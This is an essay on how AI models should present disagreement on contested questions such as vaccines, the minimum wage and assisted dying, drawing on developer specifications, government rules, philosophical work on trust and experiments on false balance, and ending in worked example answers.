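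Venugopal's trilemma is close to being true by definition, since an answer that doesn't follow from the premises needs another premise. It also exaggerates the difficulty of everyday questions, because an AI can safely assume that a user asking about medicine doses wants to stay healthy. The practical advice is still good. An AI should say which value it is assuming, or give a conditional answer such as "A if the scholarship rewards merit, B if it is meant to relieve need".

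AI systems should treat the minimum wage the same way. On the median estimate collected by Dube and Zipperer, a rise that adds 10 percent to the pay of 1,000 workers eliminates about 13 jobs. An AI that recommends the rise has judged that higher pay for the other 987 outweighs those job losses. It could instead give the user these figures and say that the answer depends on how much they care about the people who lose work. If the user then says that lost jobs worry them most, the AI can give a definite answer based on that value.

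Facts and values are sometimes hard to separate. Bellolio points out that people on both sides of the abortion debate can agree that persons have a right to life but disagree about whether a fetus is a person. Similarly, people who agree that the law should prevent harm to others may disagree about whether a teenager's heavy cannabis use harms the parents. An AI that labels such questions "factual" or "moral" may be taking a side. It can instead explain that the two sides use the word "person" or "harm" differently.

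### Justifying the facts behind a law

Public reason liberals want the moral principles behind laws to be acceptable to all reasonable citizens, because the state forces people to obey those laws. Bellolio asks whether disputed facts should meet the same standard, such as the safety of a vaccine that the state requires children to have.

He considers two reasons for saying no. The first is that factual beliefs may matter less to people than moral ones, so changing one's mind about economics does not threaten one's identity the way losing a religion would. The second is that moral disputes have no authority comparable to the experts who can settle factual ones.

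Bellolio rejects both reasons. Some factual beliefs are central to people's identities, as belief in the resurrection is for Christians, and opinions on climate change have become signs of political loyalty. Facts can also determine a law as much as values do. If two people with the same relevant values disagree about a policy only because they disagree about a fact, that fact determines whether the state will coerce them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, politicians said they were following the science, but they also weighed the lives of older people against children's schooling.

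He argues that citizens no longer trust the same experts. In his view, many people who reject a scientific consensus are sincere and may reason as well as those who accept it, but they are "epistemically unlucky" in whom they trust. He concludes that the state owes them a justification too, though it need not adopt their beliefs. He says, for example, that policy need not accommodate the claim that vaccines cause autism.

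This duty falls on governments, but it affects what an AI should include when it explains a law. If a parent asks why a school requires the MMR vaccine, the AI should give the evidence that it is safe and the reason for protecting other children, not just say that experts recommend it. That answer gives the parent the reasons they are owed without suggesting that the science is unsettled. Bellolio does not settle whether expert consensus is enough justification or whether the wider public must accept it. If the public must accept it, a parent who distrusts every medical study could be owed a justification that nobody can give.

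## Who may set the rules for AI answers

Somebody has to choose a standard for presenting disagreement and decide how it applies to topics such as vaccines, the minimum wage or assisted dying. Developers now make most of these decisions through training and written rules. Governments have started to set conditions too, and users can change some of the rules for their own conversations.

### OpenAI's rules for contested topics

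OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document describing how the models behind ChatGPT should behave. The October 2025 version treats three kinds of question differently:

- **Factual questions**, such as whether the Earth is flat: the model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support.
- **Moral questions**, such as whether euthanasia should be legal: it should generally describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance.
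- **Questions about fundamental human rights violations**, such as whether slavery should be legal: it should clearly say that these are wrong.

Under these rules, a model can tell a parent that the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism, but should not say whether Parliament was right about assisted dying. The minimum wage is less clear. Whether it reduces employment is a factual question, so the model may say which estimate the evidence favours. Whether to raise it is closer to one of OpenAI's examples, whether to increase taxes on the wealthy, where the sample answer gives the case for and against without taking a side.

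When a topic has several perspectives, the model should present the strongest arguments for each significant position and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". But acceptance and evidence can differ. In April 2020, the aerosol scientists had good reasons for their view of COVID-19 but little official acceptance. The rule leaves whoever trains the model to decide how to weigh the two when they differ, and whether to count acceptance among experts or among the public.

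When a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, OpenAI accepts either a summary of what proponents and critics argue or a reply that begins "I don't have any opinions on that". The second reply is harder to defend, because Pradhan and colleagues found that models have measurable leanings that can affect their advice. If a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, the model in OpenAI's sample reply flips an imaginary coin. This keeps the company's influence out of the answer but does not help someone who wanted a considered judgement.

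Each rule also has a level of authority, which determines who can change it. Nobody outside OpenAI can override rules at the top two levels. Objectivity is a "user" rule, so users and businesses that build products on the model can override it with an explicit instruction. In one example, a business tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model then answers "No" when a user asks if it believes in the policy. OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction. It generally allows this kind of customisation, though its usage policies forbid some forms of deception.

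Other companies' customisations must not introduce biases or omissions that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. The rules for ChatGPT are stricter. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment never to use system messages, the company's background instructions, to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. This commitment doesn't cover people who use the same model through another company's app.

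OpenAI considers refusing to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda", because silence favours the status quo. But its rule that no topic is off limits is only a "guideline", the lowest level of authority, so the context of a conversation can override it without an explicit instruction.

### Who approves the rules

OpenAI argues that even a highly intelligent model needs such rules, because "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" when values conflict. It also says that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society would mean judging morality at a very broad level. OpenAI already makes some moral judgements, since staying neutral on euthanasia but not on slavery requires one. Writing these judgements down at least lets people see them and object.

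Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the *Model Spec*, and a group of staff from across the company approves the final text. The company says public feedback has led to many changes. Outsiders can therefore influence the rules, but they have no vote in the process OpenAI describes.

OpenAI has changed its Model Spec several times since 2024. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced that the February 2025 version "explicitly embraces intellectual freedom". *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for users aged 13 to 17. Because the text is public, people can compare versions and ask why something changed.

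A published rule is of limited use if its main term is vague. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* criticises OpenAI for promising that ChatGPT would have no political bias "in any direction" without defining bias. The company tested for behaviours such as stating personal political opinions, amplifying a user's emotional language and covering only one side. A model could avoid all of these and still choose weak arguments for one side, and critics would have no definition to cite.

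### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (2026) in January and calls it "the final authority" on its vision for Claude models. The company aims to keep its other guidance and training consistent with the document. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the constitution directly in training, including to create synthetic data and rank responses. It also describes a shift from rigid rules towards reasoning from principles, although some absolute bans remain.

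By default, Claude should give balanced information on political questions and not volunteer political opinions. It should present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Businesses that build on Claude can change these defaults. Because the defaults depend largely on consensus to separate settled questions from open ones, applying them involves the difficulties of judging a consensus, such as whether its members reached it independently.

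Principles can cover cases that the rule writers didn't foresee. For example, a principle could guide how a model treats a government web page that contradicts a scientific consensus, even if no rule covers that case. But it is harder to show that a model has broken a principle than a specific rule. If two models give different verdicts on the minimum wage, both could plausibly be called balanced.

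### Government requirements

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which limits federal agencies to buying language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", is that a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", is that developers should not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts.

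The order applies only to government purchases, but it could still affect what chatbots tell the public if developers find it cheaper to train one model for all their customers. It also lets companies disclose ideological judgements through documents such as specifications and system prompts, which gives them another reason to publish their rules.

The two principles resemble a distinction between questions on which the evidence is unsettled and questions on which people's values differ. But the order gives no way to tell them apart, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of "ideological dogma", so it takes a side in a political dispute even though it calls for AI that takes none. Officials could also misuse the truth-seeking principle. Four months after the order, the CDC rewrote its page on vaccines and autism, and an official who relied on that page could object to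 a model's answer that the question is settled.

Voters can remove a government but not a company's managers. However, the party in power has a stake in how AI describes its policies, so governments are better placed to require disclosure or a neutral procedure than to approve particular answers. For example, an agency could use maximum equal approval to test neutrality without deciding which answer is neutral.

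The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It doesn't require chatbots to be politically neutral, so developers decide how to answer most contested questions.

Governments can also override developers' own commitments. OpenAI promises that adapting ChatGPT to a particular country will never override objectivity, except to comply with the law. A government could therefore pass a law requiring one-sided answers. OpenAI commits to being transparent when local laws significantly change how its models behave.

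### How an author's name changes a model's rating

Rules about balance don't settle how much it should matter who makes an argument. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) discusses experiments that keep the argument the same and change the name attached to it.

Loi first ran 26 exploratory tests on German and Swiss politics with two older models. In two of these tests, naming an unexpected author moved Claude Sonnet 4's ratings in opposite directions. It rated an argument for keeping Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing at 0.65 out of 1 with no author, but at 0.60 when the argument came from a leader of the Social Democrats, because this seemed inconsistent with her party's position. An argument for relaxing the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 under the name of Christian Lindner, a former finance minister known for fiscal conservatism. The model's explanation was that the economic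 pressures must be severe if even he supported reform.

The ratings in each test usually came from a single conversation, so earlier answers may have affected later ones. Loi therefore ran a larger, preregistered study, in which models gave 2,976 ratings in separate requests. In one comparison, GPT-6 Sol rated two arguments about US AI policy under the names of CODEPINK, an anti-war organisation, and College Republicans, a student group:

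| Argument | CODEPINK | College Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.28 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 | +0.02 |

The difference in ratings between the two names changes by 0.30 from one row to the other, so the effect of the name must depend on the argument. If the model favoured one group by a fixed amount, the difference would be the same in both rows, and a better argument would be rated higher by the same amount under both names. Even together, these two effects could not produce the change.

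Loi suggests that the model rated the argument lower because an anti-war group seemed unlikely to make a national security argument. The study doesn't prove this, because the groups also differ in familiarity and credibility. It also didn't include ratings without a named author, so it can't show whether naming CODEPINK lowered the rating or naming College Republicans raised it. The effect varied between systems, and for GPT-4o and an evaluator called Jev, it stayed below 0.05 in every pair tested.

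Such an effect could distort an answer about assisted dying. If a disabled campaigner argued for legalisation, a model that associated disabled campaigners with opposing it might describe the argument as weak. The user would then get a poor account of the argument, and might not learn that the campaigner's view was unusual.

### Loi's proposal for an epistemic constitution

AI systems mostly deal with testimony, meaning claims they can't check directly, so it matters who is speaking. If a tobacco executive admits that smoking is dangerous, for example, the admission may deserve extra weight because it goes against the executive's interests. This inference fails if the executive never said it, or if making the admission didn't harm those interests. Loi thinks AI should ignore the speaker when the claim is a mathematical proof, which a reader can check without knowing who wrote it.

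Loi therefore wants AI systems to keep three questions apart: how good the argument is, how credible the source is on the subject, and whether the source really said it. More generally, he proposes an "epistemic constitution", a set of explicit rules for how AI systems form and express beliefs. A *Platonic* constitution, in his terms, would set out the correct way to reason and treat departures from it as errors. He prefers a *Liberal* one, which protects the conditions people need to inquire together and leaves the conclusions open.

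To test a rule, Loi adapts an idea from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A rule is acceptable if nobody who wants inquiry to be cooperative and self-correcting could reasonably reject it. He derives eight principles:

- **Transparency:** show the reasons, evidence and judgements about sources behind an answer.
- **Costly signal crediting:** give testimony more weight when it cost the speaker something and the cost is a reason to trust it.
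- **Challenge-responsiveness:** answer objections with reasons.
- **Revisability:** change in response to good reasons but not social pressure.
- **Calibration:** express neither too much confidence nor too little.
- **Provenance:** distinguish claims that come from training, inference, the conversation or a search.
- **Representation fairness:** describe disagreements so that people can recognise their own positions.
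- **Gaming resistance:** don't change a judgement because somebody has reworded the question.

Several of these rules would improve an answer on the minimum wage. The AI would say whether it had found Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez's analysis in a search or was relying on its training, and it would describe their objection in terms they would accept. It would not change its estimate of job losses if a user said only "I don't believe you".

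The principles are less useful for deciding who has authority. Loi doesn't say how developers should build them into a model, and he leaves the task of turning them into standards for auditors to future work. Two systems could follow all eight principles and reach different conclusions. Loi considers this appropriate, but it makes violations hard to prove. Somebody must still judge which objections are reasonable. A person who believes that vaccines cause autism may sincerely want inquiry to correct itself, and may reject how an AI applied the calibration principle. Whoever dismisses this objection exercises the kind of authority that Loi wanted to make open to challenge.

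The two kinds of constitution also differ less sharply than their names suggest. Crediting costly testimony is itself a view about what counts as evidence. Loi accepts this, but says a Liberal constitution keeps such views open to revision. A Platonic designer could also revise the rules, so the difference depends largely on whether people outside the company can get them revised.

### The case for human intermediaries

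*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* objects to giving any single authority the final word, however good its rules. It criticises what it calls the centralised "techno-legal" approach, in which governments and companies use AI to find misinformation and then delete, demote or correct it.

The argument begins with a circular problem. Developers can know that a claim is misinformation only if they know that the process that flagged it is reliable, but to know that, they must already know that the claims it flags are misinformation.

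The paper argues that if developers relied on expert consensus, they would still have to choose which consensuses to trust. Some experts join a consensus for practical reasons while keeping their doubts. The philosopher Peter Vickers lists 30 examples of scientific facts that are very unlikely to change, such as that the Sun is a star, but few political disputes depend on facts like these.

The paper would rely instead on *knowledge intermediaries*, the journalists, podcasters, campaign groups and others who carry information from experts to the public. It distinguishes internal trust, which is experts' trust in one another's work, from external trust, which is the public's trust in experts. Good data can earn internal trust, but most people can't assess it. An intermediary who knows a community can address its particular worries when explaining why a vaccine is safe. Rival intermediaries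 can also expose mistakes. If AI removes a false claim, those rivals lose the chance to find out why people believed it. If AI only promotes the official view, people who distrust officials may conclude that the system is rigged against them. The paper would therefore treat AI as one fallible intermediary among many.

The circle is easier to escape than the paper suggests. It gives the phrase "killer vaccine" as an example of misinformation, citing European figures of about one reported death per 100,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine and noting that a death after vaccination isn't necessarily caused by it. Developers can use the same evidence. The paper accepts that people can be confident about such obvious cases, and objects mainly to making these judgements about large numbers of disputed claims. That objection is justified, since even a fairly accurate filter can flag many legitimate views.

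A chatbot that answers a parent's question also does less damage than software that deletes posts, because every website the parent might consult is still there. But it could still weaken human intermediaries such as newspapers. If people ask a chatbot instead of reading a newspaper, the newspaper may lose the readers who pay for its reporting, and the chatbot will have fewer independent sources. An AI can reduce this risk by naming the people who investigated a claim and linking to their work.

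Decentralisation has its own difficulty, which the paper calls the *symmetry problem*. Bad intermediaries can copy whatever good ones do to win trust. The paper argues that there is usually no neutral way to tell them apart, and that pretending otherwise is worse. On the MMR vaccine, this position puts a lot of faith in public argument. Researchers and journalists spent 27 years rebutting Wakefield's study, and the CDC still changed its page. An AI that waited for the argument to end would have nothing to tell a parent whose child is due for a vaccination next week.

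### Letting users choose

Users could also set the rules for themselves. They could ask for a verdict on every open question, or on none. They could also ask the AI to assume, when discussing assisted dying, that protecting vulnerable people matters more than individual choice. Such settings respect users' autonomy, and the company doesn't have to choose one moral outlook for everybody.

OpenAI already lets users explicitly override its models' default of objectivity, and says the models should generally write an argument for any point on the spectrum of opinion if a user asks. OpenAI explains that the instruction has to be explicit so that users can see when a model departs from its usual factual stance. A model therefore shouldn't infer from someone's past conversations that they want to hear their own views repeated.

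It is less clear how saved preferences fit these rules. A setting such as "always answer as a socialist" is an explicit instruction, but it is also customisation. OpenAI says customisation in ChatGPT should never override rules above the guideline level, which include objectivity.

The main risk is that people will choose answers that agree with them. Participants in the survey by Stray and colleagues only slightly preferred answers written for their own side to balanced ones, so many people might keep a balanced setting. But people choosing a setting for their own conversations may want agreement more than those participants did, and after a few months they may forget they asked for it. The AI's support would then seem like independent confirmation.

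Some choices also affect other people. A parent who set an AI to cast doubt on vaccines would be putting their child at risk, along with other children who could catch measles from that child.

Users should therefore have most control over style and values, and least over whether the evidence has settled a question. An AI can let them choose how long an answer is, whether it gives a verdict, and which moral priorities it assumes. They can also ask for the best case against vaccines, for example to prepare for a debate, as long as the AI says the case is one-sided and the evidence points the other way. When a saved preference changes an answer on a contested question, a short note such as "you asked me to put protection first" would remind users why they are getting that answer.

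### Appeals from outside the company

People who disagree with a developer's rule need some way to challenge it. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes a model from social media, Meta's Oversight Board. This independent body hears users' appeals against the company's content decisions, and its rulings set precedents for later cases.

A similar board for AI could review a developer's guidance on a topic and a sample of replies, since a chatbot writes a new reply for every user and the board couldn't review each one. Published rules make such a review easier. *SpecEval* (2025), for example, describes a way to audit whether a provider's written specification, its models' answers and its models' judgements of those answers are consistent with one another.

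The board would also need the power to question the rules, because a bad rule can be applied consistently. Economists who think there is strong evidence that the minimum wage causes job losses could ask the board to review guidance under which a model treats the minimum wage as an open question. The developer would have to publish its reasons and either change the guidance or explain why not. The board's members could also be wrong, and a company that appointed and paid them could choose people unlikely to challenge it. It would be safer to have several outside groups nominate them and to publish any dissenting opinions with each ruling.

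## Wording an answer so that readers understand the disagreement

Two answers can give the same facts about a disagreement and still leave readers with different impressions. Suppose an AI accurately reports that 93 percent of economists support a claim, then quotes one economist from each side. Readers may remember the quotations better than the number. Psychologists have tested how people respond to reports of expert disagreement, mostly using news articles and short summaries rather than chatbot answers.

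### Quoting one expert from each side

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether a quotation from each side would mislead people even when they had been told how expert opinion divided. In three experiments, each with 195 to 301 people in the US, participants saw how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films positive, mixed or negative reviews. Most critics had praised five of the films, and opinion on the other five was mixed. Some participants also read excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews of each film, labelled as such. Everyone then estimated each film's overall score on a review website, from 0 to 100.

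The excerpts made it harder to tell the two kinds of film apart. In the third experiment, participants who saw only the counts rated the good films 35.1 points above the others on average, compared with 30.5 points for those who also read the excerpts. In the first two experiments, the excerpts reduced the gap by about a point or less. Participants in those experiments didn't have to rate each excerpt, so they may have paid less attention to the excerpts.

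A fourth experiment used polls of leading economists. Each of the 393 participants saw one of four statements and the percentages of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The economists largely agreed on two of the statements. For example, 93 percent thought a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars. They were divided on the other two, one of which came from the poll on a $9 minimum wage.

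Some participants also read one economist's comment from each side. On the two statements with strong agreement, they thought there was much less agreement among the economists than other participants thought, and were less likely to think there was enough to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on the divided statements. Participants could have avoided underestimating the agreement, because the percentages alone were enough to work out that two economists picked at random would give the same answer on the carbon tax about 87 percent of the time.

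An AI can't solve the problem by moving the numbers to the top, because it made no difference whether participants saw the percentages before or after the comments. But the order of the comments affected one result. Participants rated the case for basing policy on expert opinion at 3.25 out of 5 when the economist who agreed with the statement came first, and at 2.87 when the other economist did. An AI should therefore usually begin with the better-supported view.

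Koehler suggests that readers may not allow for how the quotations were chosen, or that two opposing comments may make them picture opinion as evenly split. The experiments didn't test topics on which people already have strong views, such as vaccines.

### How far a statement of consensus helps

Koehler also reviews earlier experiments on vaccines and autism, in which balanced articles made readers think experts disagreed more than they did. Telling readers where most of the evidence or expert opinion lay weakened the effect. In one of these experiments, the numbers did more to correct readers' own beliefs when the article included a photograph of scientists who held the majority view. In other research, a vaguer statement that one expert was in the minority did not completely remove the effect. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes a similar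 result, in which a statement emphasising the consensus reduced the weight readers gave to climate change deniers.

An AI should state what share of experts hold each view, but it should not expect those figures to cancel out the effect of quoting both sides. It could leave out the quotations and give the minority's size and reason in one sentence, such as "Two percent disagreed, and one of them argued that a large enough carbon tax is not feasible worldwide." These experiments did not test such a sentence, but it avoids giving the two sides matching paragraphs.

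Reporting disagreement can also reduce trust. Schipani's *Journalism and Public Trust in Science* cites a 2020 review by Gustafson and Rice of research on how people respond to scientific uncertainty. Disagreement among experts was the only kind of uncertainty that consistently had negative effects on people's beliefs and intentions. A few studies found no effect, and none found a positive one. Some loss of confidence is reasonable, but not when one or two dissenters make readers doubt something that scientists have good evidence for.

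There is less evidence on how people respond when a chatbot gives them several views. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, had five students develop a position on a philosophical question with ChatGPT. One complained that it listed what different people think "as if it is being extremely careful and safe" and left out a lot of context. Another found the list muddled because the views didn't respond to one another. Five students are too few to represent users in general, but approval ratings could miss complaints like theirs. In the survey by Stray and colleagues, both sides approved of balanced answers, but this doesn't show that they understood why the other side disagreed.

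### Whether honest reporting can mislead

Many people expect scientists to agree about anything they really know. So readers who are accurately told that scientists disagree may wrongly conclude that scientists know very little. Experts have sometimes responded by hiding their disagreements.

Beatty (2006), in *Masking Disagreement among Experts*, examined a group of scientists who had to set the maximum acceptable dose of radiation. Concerns about credibility and authority affected how they weighed consensus against accurately reporting the extent of their disagreement. The blog post *Masking Expert Disagreement* quotes two reasons Beatty considers for hiding disagreement. Experts may think the public benefits when they speak with one voice, like parents who put aside their differences in front of the children. They may also fear that an open dispute would make people doubt their competence.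 Experts with a good track record could point to that instead, so the post raises the question of whether people can infer a poor record from hidden disagreement. If people knew that committees wrote unanimous reports whether or not their members agreed, they would also have less reason to believe the reports on which members did agree.

The philosopher Stephen John argues in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018) that scientists have no basic duty to be transparent, sincere or honest. Moore explains the reasoning in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* (2018). Someone who accepts a scientific claim on trust assumes that claims meeting scientific standards deserve belief, and that scientific institutions work well enough for this claim to have met them. But people often judge the institutions by a mistaken idea of how science works. In 2009, leaked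 emails showed climate scientists discussing a "trick" with temperature data and ways to keep papers out of an international report. The emails contained no evidence of fraud, but many readers thought they did.

John therefore thinks experts may sometimes "well-lead" an audience, which means bringing people to true beliefs by hiding uncertainty or giving falsely precise figures. In one of his examples, a shepherd sees a single wolf and shouts that a pack is attacking. The townsfolk correctly conclude that the sheep are in danger, and they save them. But John rules out "wishful speaking", which means passing on poorly established claims for a purpose other than knowledge. An AI would be well-leading if it told a parent that every health agency agrees about vaccines and autism. That claim would be false because of the CDC's page, but the parent would end up with the right belief about the vaccine.

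Moore objects that well-leading works only while the audience trusts the speaker and doesn't know what the speaker is doing. An AI would find this especially hard to sustain, because any user can ask "Does any agency disagree?" It would then have to abandon the strategy or tell another lie. Moore also points out that people rarely judge experts by themselves, and instead rely on "trust proxies", such as journalists, campaign groups and parliamentary inquiries, to examine the experts for them. If a user asks about the climate emails, an AI could report what the inquiries found, so the user doesn't have to interpret scientists' private messages.

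*Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* (Figdor, 2023), a reply to John in *Episteme*, defends sincerity, transparency and honesty. Scientific institutions now compete with many other sources for the public's belief, and being open is one way to earn priority over them. Figdor adds that well-leading, like wishful speaking, is wrong because it treats people's beliefs as mere means. An honest speaker can still choose effective words. The shepherd could have shouted "A wolf is killing the sheep, come now!", which is true and just as urgent.

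The argument about respect is strong, but there is less evidence that openness wins back trust. One of Figdor's examples is a 1969 BBC broadcast about the British royal family's ordinary activities. Figdor credits it with restoring support for the monarchy, but it is weak evidence of how people react to disagreement among scientists.

Schipani proposes changing what people trust scientists for. Under the *consensus model*, people should trust scientific claims when scientists agree on them. This works for the dangers of smoking, but most science that matters for policy hasn't reached so firm a consensus. Schipani imagines a journalist, Natalie, writing early in the COVID-19 pandemic about whether everyone should wear a mask. Most of the evidence suggests that masks help, some suggests they make no difference, and a little suggests they could increase transmission. If Natalie reports all three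 views, some readers may decide not to wear a mask. If she reports only the leading view so that people will wear masks, she comes close to manipulating them.

Under Schipani's *responsiveness model*, people should trust scientists who respond to evidence and to the public's values, even if those scientists disagree. Natalie can then report all three views and explain why most of the evidence favours masks. She should also ask scientists what evidence would change their minds, and trust them less if they have no answer.

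Some research supports this model. In one study that Schipani cites, people who thought of science as a continual process of evaluation were more likely to agree with scientists about climate change, vaccines and evolution. This is a correlation, so teaching people to think this way might not change their beliefs. In another study, people who saw mask mandates as a moral infringement of their rights were more open to wearing a mask when a message acknowledged their view before arguing against it. Schipani accepts that the public's image of science will change slowly, and that reports of disagreement will do some harm until it does.

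Honestly reporting that scientists disagree can mislead readers who expect them to be unanimous, but an AI can correct this by adding information. Instead of writing only "Scientists disagree about masks," it could write "Scientists are still testing how well masks work, and they disagree, but most of the evidence so far suggests that masks help." This is also honest, and it helps readers interpret the disagreement.

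### What a report of disagreement can contain

An AI can report up to five things about a disagreement. The table shows how it might word each one in an answer about the minimum wage, with a word count.

| Element | Example | Words | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| That it exists | "Economists disagree about this." | 4 | A reason to ask more |
| Distribution | "In an older poll, 34 percent of leading economists expected noticeable harm and 32 percent did not." | 17 | How common each view is |
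| Reasons | "Some studies find almost no job losses, but critics say that dividing jobs by population hides them." | 17 | Something the reader can examine |
| Kind of evidence | "Both sides compare places that raised the minimum wage with places that did not." | 14 | How directly the evidence bears on the question |
| What would settle it | "It would help to know whether people leave a state because of the increase." | 14 | What new evidence to look for |

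All five together take 66 words. If there is room for only one sentence, the shortest, "economists disagree", is the worst choice because it fits a 50–50 split as well as a 98–2 one. The distribution of opinion helps readers who can't judge the arguments, while the reasons and the kind of evidence behind them come closest to Gerken's principles for science reporting. But reasons often need explaining, and a reader who has never thought about population figures may need another 30 words to see why dividing by them matters.

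People often don't say what would settle a disagreement, though doing so takes little space. This extends Schipani's question about what would change a scientist's mind to the whole dispute. Sometimes the honest answer is that evidence alone won't settle it, as with assisted dying.

Some kinds of uncertainty don't suit numbers. *Beyond Quantification* (Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes gaps in knowledge, which more information could fill, from uncertainty about how to interpret a situation or what would be right. It can help a doctor to know that a bacterial infection is 70 percent likely, but a percentage is much less help in deciding whether to record a suspicion of domestic abuse. The paper suggests that an AI could mark which parts of its feedback depend on contested interpretations and ask open questions about them. It proposes that doctors, teachers and other professionals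 work out the wording together, but doesn't test whether such wording improves decisions.

### Three written-out answers

The answers below apply these elements to the three example questions. In each table, the left column contains the complete answer, one sentence per row, and the right column gives the reason for each sentence.

**Does the MMR vaccine cause autism?**

| Answer | Choice |
|---|---|
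| No, the MMR vaccine does not cause autism. | Gives a verdict without hedging, because the question is settled |
| A 2026 study of 2.5 million children found no increase in autism diagnoses after the vaccine, and a World Health Organization review of 31 studies found no causal link. | Gives the evidence before any objection |
| You may have seen a US government page that says studies have not ruled out a link. | Mentions a dissenting view that the parent may come across, without quoting it |
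| No study can rule out every possible effect in every child, but researchers have looked for this one in several large studies without finding it. | Answers the objection immediately |
| If large studies began to find more autism among vaccinated children, scientists would have to look again. | Says what would change the answer |

This answer takes fewer than 100 words. It doesn't say what share of scientists agree, but the AI could add that on request.

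**Do moderate rises in the minimum wage reduce employment?**

| Answer | Choice |
|---|---|
| Probably, but the effect seems to be small. | Gives a verdict with moderate confidence |
| In the middle estimate from 72 published studies, job losses cancel about 13 percent of the extra pay that workers could have gained. | Says how small, and where the figure comes from |
| Economists still disagree about whether the studies that find almost no losses are reliable. | Says exactly what the disagreement is about |
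| One of them looked at 138 increases, but when two economists reran it in 2026 and held population constant, they found significant losses. | Gives the critics' reason and shows that the two results are not independent |
| In an older poll of leading US economists, 34 percent expected a $9 minimum wage to make jobs noticeably harder to find for low-skilled workers, and 32 percent disagreed. | Gives the distribution and warns that it may be out of date |
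| It would help to know whether people leave a state because of an increase or for other reasons. | Says what could settle part of the dispute |

The poll is from before 2016, so the economists could not have considered the recent studies. If the AI can find a newer survey that asked a similar question, it should use that instead. Otherwise, it could drop the sentence, since readers may take an old figure as a description of current opinion.

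**Should assisted dying be legal?**

| Answer | Choice |
|---|---|
| People disagree about this mainly because they weigh a dying person's wishes against the risk to others differently. | Explains the disagreement without saying whether there is a right answer |
| Supporters think that someone who is dying should be able to choose to end their suffering. | Gives a reason that supporters would recognise as theirs |
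| Opponents fear that vulnerable people would come under pressure, and some believe that helping a person to die is always wrong. | Keeps a worry about consequences separate from a moral principle |
| Better forecasts of how long patients will live could make a law safer, but would not settle whether it is right. | Separates the factual question from the moral one |
| In September 2026, British MPs voted 286 to 270 against a bill for terminally ill adults in England and Wales, a year after passing an almost identical one. | Shows how closely lawmakers divided, without treating the vote as evidence of who is right |
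| If you tell me which concern matters most to you, I can work through what it implies. | Gives no verdict, but offers to help the user reach one |

Supporters come first here, which could give them a small advantage. No view has a better claim to that position, so a developer could have the AI vary the order between conversations. The answer also leaves out many views, such as allowing assisted dying only for certain illnesses. A user who wants to see how such views relate may need a format other than a paragraph.

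### The Conceptual Multiverse

Ye and colleagues built the *conceptual multiverse*, a system that shows an open-ended question as a tree of choices, with an answer at the end of each path. The choices include assumptions, values and ways of understanding the question. They took the idea from statistics, where a *multiverse analysis* repeats a study with different defensible methods, such as dividing or not dividing employment by current population, and reports how the result changes.

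An AI agent first generates the tree. For "Should we fear death?", it might begin by asking whether the user wants to approach the question through what death takes away or through what it feels like to face it. Each option leads to further questions and eventually to an answer. A second agent then runs six checks, including these:

- **Completeness:** another AI model looks for a plausible option that the tree has left out.
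- **Faithfulness:** choosing an option must not commit the user to more than the option says.
- **Consistency:** no option may contradict the user's earlier choices.

A third agent repairs whatever fails. Ye and colleagues worked with one expert each in philosophy, AI alignment and poetry to adjust the prompts and the checks. Afterwards, the checks matched the experts' verdicts on 91 percent of new test cases.

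The user sees one question at a time, with its options laid out as in a survey. A small map shows where they are in the tree, and a list of the answers they can still reach gets shorter as they choose. They can also start with an answer and see which choices lead to it. On assisted dying, a user could compare two opposing answers and find the question that separates them, such as whether the risk of pressure on some patients outweighs the wishes of others.

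Ye and colleagues tested the system with 15 students, five in each field. The philosophy students each wrote an essay after using ChatGPT, then revised it after exploring the tree. One reversed their answer, one restructured the essay, two changed a definition or conclusion, and one added open questions at the end. A student who kept the same answer said the tree provided "a mental map" of how the arguments differed. Another worried about "losing the plot" among so many positions but found the tree helpful overall. Philosophy trees contained 60 decisions and 140 answers on average, far more than most people would explore to answer a passing question.

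Every student used the tree second, so some of the changes may have come from spending more time on the question. A fairer test would have had half of them use the tree first, or given some a second session with ChatGPT. The study also didn't test whether students could describe opposing views more accurately afterwards, the outcome that matters most for presenting disagreement.

The tree format would suit assisted dying better than vaccines. A tree that listed "vaccines cause autism" and "vaccines do not cause autism" side by side would create false balance through its layout, even if the text under each option were accurate. The completeness check might not prevent this, because it tests for missing options rather than badly supported ones. For the minimum wage, a tree could show how the estimate changes with each choice of method, but it should also mark which choices economists consider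 sound. In either case, the AI could give a short written answer first and offer the tree to users who want to explore further.

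## Testing how an AI presents disagreement

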